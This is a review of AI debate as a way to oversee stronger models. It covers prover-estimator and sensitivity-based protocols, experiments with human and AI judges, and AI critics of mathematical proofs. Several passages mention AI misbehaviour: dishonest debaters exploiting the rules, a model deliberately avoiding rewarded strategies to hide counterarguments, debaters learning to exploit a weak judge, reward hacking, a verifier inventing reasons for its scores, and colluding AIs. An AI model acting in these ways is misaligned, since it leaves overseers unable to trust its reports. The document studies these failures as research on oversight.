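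Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts that must all be true for the claim to hold. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each part a 90% probability of being true and the whole claim 0%. Alice will most likely pick a true part, for which Bob's figure is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again at the next level, he will be off by only one point, and she gains very little from either error.

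Unfortunately, Bob can also give each part 90% and the whole claim 0% when Alice's claim is true. He is then completely wrong about the claim, but Alice can show only that he is slightly wrong about each part.

To prevent this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) requires Alice's argument to be stable, which means that small errors about the parts cause only small errors about the conclusion. Suppose each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors combine. In the example, errors of 0.1 about the parts produce an error of 1 about the claim, so ρ is at least 10. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ from each level to the next, so an honest Alice eventually gains more points than she lost because of Bob's earlier answers.

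An honest Alice with a stable argument is guaranteed a minimum expected score if she can answer every part of it. If she lies, Bob can keep her score low on average, whether or not her argument is stable. When no stable argument exists, the protocol therefore rejects a true claim rather than risk accepting a false one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe such a rejection there as returning no answer, and admit that the protocol is not very useful if this happens often.

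Bob may also need a lot of computation. The proven upper bound on it includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of parts, and for ten parts this factor is already about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob, but constructing it by the proof's method would take exponential time, so training would have to find it some other way.

The main theorem of this work was wrong in an earlier preprint. The definition of stability limited changes in the probability of each part given the others, when it should have limited changes in the probability of each part on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors.

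In a comment on the 2025 announcement, Barnes said that the technical work had impressed her, but she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as "a proof which requires all the steps to be correct". She thought the difficulty had always been telling good long arguments from bad ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not do.

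She would like a protocol that can tell whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. They probably could in the proof that a primality test works, because they understand the ideas and can quickly see whether a lemma is false. They have no such understanding of where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. Irving agreed with her comment. He also told another reader that the protocol requires Bob to know whatever Alice knows.

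### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that lets Bob attack the structure of an argument directly. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which of them are true. Bob can object that a few mistakes among the parts would overturn the claim, and if he is right, he wins immediately. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't have to know which parts are false. They repeat the exchange on that part until the judge can decide what is left.

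The example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, so checking one of those at random exposes the lie at least one time in four. If there are 99 papers, she relies on 66 and is wrong about at least 17 of them. Checking ten of the 66 at random would miss all her errors at most about 4% of the time.

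Now suppose she says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A mistake about one of those 50 would reverse the result. If Bob checks one of them at random, he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake, and he can be certain only if he checks all 50, so he would do better to object.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number equivalent to the ρ in the definition of stability. To calculate it, we give each part a weight, so that any set of parts whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the parts is ρ. If Alice relies on 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn her claim, so each paper can have a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she relies on 50, one error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight. If the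 errors overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part.

The weights do not have to be equal. If the claim with 66 papers also depends on one key assumption, that assumption needs a weight of 1. This raises ρ to about 4.9, so Bob examines the assumption about one time in five. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, most computations in practice will have at least one such critical point.

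If the argument has d levels, Bob has to pick a false part at every level. His chance is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs about ρ^d debates to catch a lie. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he succeeds in one debate in 64, and 191 debates give him a 95% chance of catching the lie. If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts, the argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 separate questions, so running 191 debates takes far less work than checking them all.

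Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average, and only if Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy.

No protocol can do much better under the same conditions. To prove this, Li and colleagues let Bob and the judge work as a team that can see the whole structure of the argument and put m questions to human judgement. Whatever method the team uses, there is a false version of the argument that the team can distinguish from the true one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. To be right 95% of the time on both the true and the false version, the team needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that is 58 questions.

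The limit counts the questions Bob answers himself by predicting human judgement. It is therefore consistent with the three-step protocol, where the judge reads one step, because Bob has already checked the others. The limit assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters can consult but not look inside.

### What this means for a mathematical proof

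A proof is a conjunction, since it establishes its conclusion only if every step is correct. Li and colleagues show that a conjunction of n parts has ρ = n, and the 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate gives mathematical proofs as a likely example of arguments that depend very precisely on their parts. Neither paper calculates the effect for a proof of a given length, so the calculation below is an inference from their results.

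Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one is false. Each step needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 1,000. With 50 random checks, Bob finds the flaw 5% of the time, and he needs 950 to find it 95% of the time. Arranging the proof in levels doesn't help, because ten chapters of ten lemmas, with ten steps in each lemma, give ρ = 10 and d = 3, and ρᵈ is again 1,000. If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, the protocol saves nothing over checking every step. The judge could insist on a lower ρ, but then Bob could defeat any long proof, even a sound one, by objecting that it is too sensitive.

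Additional proofs of the same theorem help less when a debater hides flaws deliberately than when flaws are independent accidents. Suppose Alice offers three proofs of 1,000 steps each, any one of which would be enough. Her conclusion fails only if all three have a flaw, which is unlikely if the flaws are independent accidents. But a debater who can hide one flaw can hide three, and a random check still finds a flaw only one time in 1,000, so ρ is unchanged. Even a theorem with more than one published proof can be false, as Grunwald's theorem was with two.

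This is a worst case, because Bob would rarely search at random. If he can narrow the flaw to 20 of the 1,000 steps, 20 checks are enough. Wang probably had such a lead, because the problem with Grunwald's theorem involved only the prime 2. But hunches can also mislead. Kempe's faulty step looked just like the correct one before it, so a reader who checked only unfamiliar steps would have missed it. Katz and Deligne didn't rely on hunches, because they checked every line.

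### Spreading an error over the whole proof

The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, gives a way to make a proof less sensitive. It shows how to rewrite a formal proof so that a checker can test it by reading three bits chosen at random. If the proof is wrong, the checker has a fixed chance of noticing, however long the proof is, and can repeat the test to increase that chance.

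One ingredient of such constructions spreads each piece of information over a long list. We can write the 1,000 steps as 1,000 numbers and find the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through them. We then list its values at 100,000 points, doing all the arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two different polynomials of degree at most 999 agree at no more than 999 points, so if Alice changes even one of the 1,000 numbers, at least 99,001 of the 100,000 values change. A full construction must also test whether the list really comes from such a polynomial and whether the steps obey the rules of logic.

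A judge can't use this method on a proof written for people. The rewriting turns the rule for checking a step into a formula, and evaluates the formula at points that don't correspond to any actual step. A program's code can be turned into such a formula, but a person can't judge a step that doesn't exist. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate notes that the PCP theorem is false when the checking involves a black box such as human judgement.

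In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for ways to verify a single AI system's work without an opponent, because they were concerned that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They cite a proof that no such method can cover every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check them all. Their own protocols work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong, or when the answers follow a simple algebraic formula. A proof that people check line by line usually meets neither condition.

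A formal proof does allow the rewriting, because a fixed program checks every step. But somebody has to produce the formal proof first, and a proof checker can then check all of it, as Lean did with Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate only the rest. Kempe, Grunwald, and Kapranov and Voevodsky all wrote for human readers, and nobody could turn their proofs into valid formal ones without first repairing the flaw in each.

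### Which assumptions the history breaks

Most of the obstacles in the earlier episodes correspond to an assumption in one of these theories.

| Obstacle | Example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find the faulty step | Simpson could not name a line | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
| The author leaves out steps | Kapranov and Voevodsky's short lemma | Alice writes out the whole argument |
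| One false step ruins the proof | Kempe's two swaps | The argument is stable |
| A true claim has no sound proof yet | The four-colour theorem before 1976 | An honest Alice has a correct argument |
| The critics don't know the author's theory | Mochizuki's early readers | Bob knows what Alice knows |
| Nobody neutral can rule on the disputed step | Step (xi) of Mochizuki's proof | The judge is right about the last point |
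| Readers repeat the author's mistake | Whaples's proof of Grunwald's theorem | Human errors are not systematic |

A judge's mistakes may do disproportionate damage. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who are still learning what the judge accepts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the share of wrong predictions can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels. For debate, they constructed cases where a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k when the judge makes k wrong rulings. The learner's error rate may then never fall to the judge's.

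The theorems assume a fixed question with a definite answer, so they leave out disputes about meaning, such as the arguments over what counts as a polyhedron. The protocols that split a claim into parts also need both debaters to agree on how the parts combine. Barnes and Christiano had to deal with ambiguity when they tested debate on people, so they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement had meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning is now convenient. This works against a debater who changes meanings on purpose, but Bob has to notice the ambiguity before he can ask about it, which most of Cauchy's early readers failed to do.

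Prover-estimator debate has no natural place for counterexamples either. Bob could use Alpöge's map to justify giving the Jacobian conjecture a probability of zero, but he could not show the map to the judge, because he only supplies probabilities. UK AISI lists bringing counterarguments back as an open problem.

The guarantees also assume that Bob does his best, but many historical errors lasted because nobody was trying to find them. Rewarding Bob should help, but Buhl and colleagues warn that a system in training might deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, for example to hide counterarguments from people. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

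Finally, debaters sometimes learn better by cooperating than by opposing each other. Lechner and colleagues give examples in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, but two who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Katz and Wiles cooperated in this way. However, a judge who relies on two AI systems to cooperate has no protection if both are willing to deceive.

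## Experiments with human and AI debates

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on people before most of this theory existed. Their debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Four colleagues took part in many of the debates, and the team also hired contractors. At first the judges came from Positly, a service that recruits people for online studies, but many paid little attention or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They wanted judges who could think carefully but could not solve the problems alone.

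Dishonest debaters exploited the original rules, so the researchers kept adding new ones. Mathematicians had run into most of the same problems, usually without anyone intending to deceive.

### Rules against evasion, ambiguity and looping

A dishonest debater could avoid precise answers and steer the debate away from a weak point. Barnes and Christiano therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both sides state their claims and may object to each other's. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Under this rule, if Kapranov and Voevodsky had called a step "obvious", a critic could have made them defend it in the next round.

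Sometimes every claim in a round of debate is true but the conclusion is still wrong. Kempe's proof had this problem because each of his two colour swaps is valid on its own. A critic who could object only to single claims might have attacked one of the swaps and lost. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which overall answer is better given the claims just made, so that a debater can attack the way the claims fit together.

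The proposed remedy for ambiguity is to question a saved copy of the opponent. People cannot be copied, so in the human debates a teammate answered instead, after reading the debate only up to the unclear statement. Cauchy had no one to answer for him in this way, and he had already seen the exception to his sum theorem when he revised it in 1853. This is partly why historians still argue about what he meant in 1821.

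The wording of the physics problems was sometimes unclear too, so a "question-definer" who saw neither the debate nor the solution ruled on what the problem meant. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had no one in that role to decide whether a cube with a hollow inside was a polyhedron.

Debates could loop because the rules let a randomly chosen debater pick the next topic. A dishonest debater could choose the same question every time, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough to judge. Under the new rule, a debater must give up some points to choose a topic, and the debate ends if neither side is willing to. The argument over Mochizuki's proof loops in a similar way, with insiders telling outsiders to study the papers and outsiders wanting a clear summary first. Deducting points for each round would end such an argument sooner, but the side that refused to give up more points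 might be right.

None of these rules dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also hard to judge. One had about 30 statements, and less than half of it was written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture took four years to become that sure. Barnes and Christiano did not report how often the honest debaters won.

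### Debates about a hidden text

Later experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story and quote passages from it to the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer and that answer is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had no arguments to read.

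Consultancy is a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not choose makes consultancy artificially bad. They consider it fairer to let the consultant choose which answer to defend.

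Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests in 2024 to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in these tests. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, those who judged debates did not consistently do better than those who answered alone.

We would expect this difference from the history of mathematics. A quotation from a hidden story is new evidence that a judge can check quickly, much like Alpöge's map. Kempe's readers had his whole proof and still missed the error, so showing them more of the text would not have helped.

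### Judges who start with a wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) studied judges who already had an opinion. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement per pair. One true statement was that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes that such aircraft never existed is more likely to accept the false alternative, that the policy was about exploratory research.

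Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Neither copy knew what the judge believed. The judge chose a statement before and after the debate and gave a confidence score each time.

Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy. In each experiment, about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Correct at the start | Correct afterwards |
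|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the discussion |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% after the debate, 57.1% after the discussion |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, so the debate corrected 15 more people than it misled. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

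The rise of 16 percentage points is less impressive than it looks, because this group started well below 50%. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and flipped a coin for their second answer, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Coin flips would give 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so it could not have gained this way.

Carro and colleagues got better evidence when they combined the individual answers into group votes, weighted by confidence. The votes' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and discussing the debate afterwards added almost nothing. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but 75% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

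### Weaker AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, the five commercial models already chose the true statement about 85% to 93% of the time. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debates, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

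In other experiments the researchers told each judge to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debate therefore moved it slightly further towards its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief. Gemini and GPT-4o both improved significantly when results for true and false beliefs were combined, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

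Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The models acting as judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn. Those with false beliefs had been given them in their instructions, which also told them to revise those beliefs if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

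Another possible explanation is that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models too weak to follow them. The human results fit this explanation less well, because people were presumably the furthest below the debaters in ability and still improved. The study did not directly vary the gap in ability between debaters and judges.

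The history of mathematics gives some support to the contrast between new information and an old belief. Alpöge's map was new information to mathematicians, who accepted it within a day, whereas Voevodsky took fifteen years to give up a theorem of his own.

Using panels of AI judges sometimes made the results worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively. The same-model panels resemble the seminar groups that studied Voevodsky's false lemma for years, since adding readers who think alike adds little scrutiny.

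None of these models had been trained to debate. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train debaters. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing the task properly.

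### Training a critic of the critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained models to criticise mathematical proofs as well as write them. Li and colleagues describe this kind of training as debate-like. It works as follows:

1. Mathematicians score a set of proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error.
2. A model called the verifier learns to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. It earns more the closer its score is to the mathematicians'.
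3. A second critic, the meta-verifier, checks whether those problems exist and justify the score. Its rating multiplies the verifier's reward.
4. A proof writer learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly, and to assess its own proofs accurately.

The meta-verifier was added because the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. With this check, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the meta-verifier itself supplied those ratings, and the verifier's scores for the proofs became no more accurate.

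The proof writer's reward depends 76% on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. If its proof is worthless, it earns 0 for claiming that the proof is perfect and 0.24 for explaining accurately what is wrong. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A zero-sum debate has no such reward for admitting a flaw.

Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Kempe likewise missed the flaw in his own proof when he revised it. The trained system completely solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates and solved the other with minor errors. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier misses an error or raises a false alarm.

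### How many errors AI reviewers find

Other researchers have measured this on both real and planted errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests a system that checks a proof one step at a time. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as small blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check each block separately. They used real errors that authors had later corrected and errors that referees had found in AI-written proofs. *K2-Horizon* also relies mainly on authors' corrections.

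Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted them in psychology papers.

| Test | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them flawed | The fatal flaw in all 10 | 3 of the 11 valid proofs failed to pass |
| 109 real errors in 100 mathematics papers | About 60% after eight runs | Several unmatched reports per paper, some perhaps correct |
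| 24 errors in AI-written research proofs | 66% in one run | 23% of reports |
| 717 mostly author-corrected errors in 200 preprints | 77.4% (best model) | Not scored |
| 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning | 70.6% and 81.1% (best system in each field) | Below 10% for most systems |
| 100 planted errors in psychology | 71% (best system) | Not measured |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the tests used different models and different kinds of error. But Barkallah and colleagues used the same small model on competition proofs and research papers, and it found about 90% of the errors in the proofs but only about 60% in the papers. In one competition solution, an early result is that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later step relies on the stronger claim that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. Checking that step in its own block exposed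 the difference.

The perfect detection score in the first row comes from only ten flawed proofs. The three valid proofs that did not pass relied on unstated conventions. One of these proofs divided by numbers that the written assumptions allowed to be zero, although specialists would assume they were nonzero. A strict reader and a specialist can disagree about such a proof without either making a mistake, as with the printed theorem that fails at ℓ = 1.

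False alarms matter most when a critic reports many errors. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the *K2-Horizon* test, made about 15 reports per paper, or roughly 3,000 in all. It found 555 of the 717 listed errors, including 45 of the 47 most serious. Some of the reports that didn't match a listed error may be correct, but nobody scored them. The model found every listed error in only 46% of the papers, and also described and rated them all correctly in only 12%.

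Instructions can matter as much as ability. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, and it found 2.4% of the mathematical errors they had planted in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 45.2%. Similarly, Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof as a referee after missing it as a listener.

Different systems also miss different errors. Litvak found that the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71. The seven that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Mathematicians also have trouble noticing omissions, such as the unstated assumption in Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula.

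### Conditions the experiments did not reproduce

None of these experiments included a debate about an argument hundreds of pages long. The debates in the October 2026 study contained at most 600 words. The AI reviewers read whole papers, but Zubeldia and colleagues excluded any over 20 pages. Mochizuki's proof has 719. A critic is also more likely to raise a false alarm about a longer proof. If it wrongly objects to one sound step in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it will object to a sound proof of 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

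The experimenters also knew the right answers, which they needed for scoring. Even the real errors in the tests of AI reviewers were ones that somebody had already found. An error like Kempe's, which went unnoticed for eleven years, would be missing from the answer key until someone found it. A model that found it first would get no credit, and the scoring might even count its report as a false alarm.

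Obfuscated arguments came closest to containing a flaw unknown to both sides, since neither debater could locate the faulty step, but both knew that the conclusion was false. In 1880, by contrast, neither Kempe nor his readers suspected an error in his proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, warns that if the model proposing a proof and the model checking it both accepted a flawed lemma, the flaw would go undetected. Whaples's proof of Grunwald's theorem is a human example.

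None of the disputes lasted for years, either. The debaters in the October 2026 study had three turns each, and the human groups then talked for 3 to 10 minutes. No judge had time to learn a new theory, and unlike Voevodsky, none had published the claim under debate.
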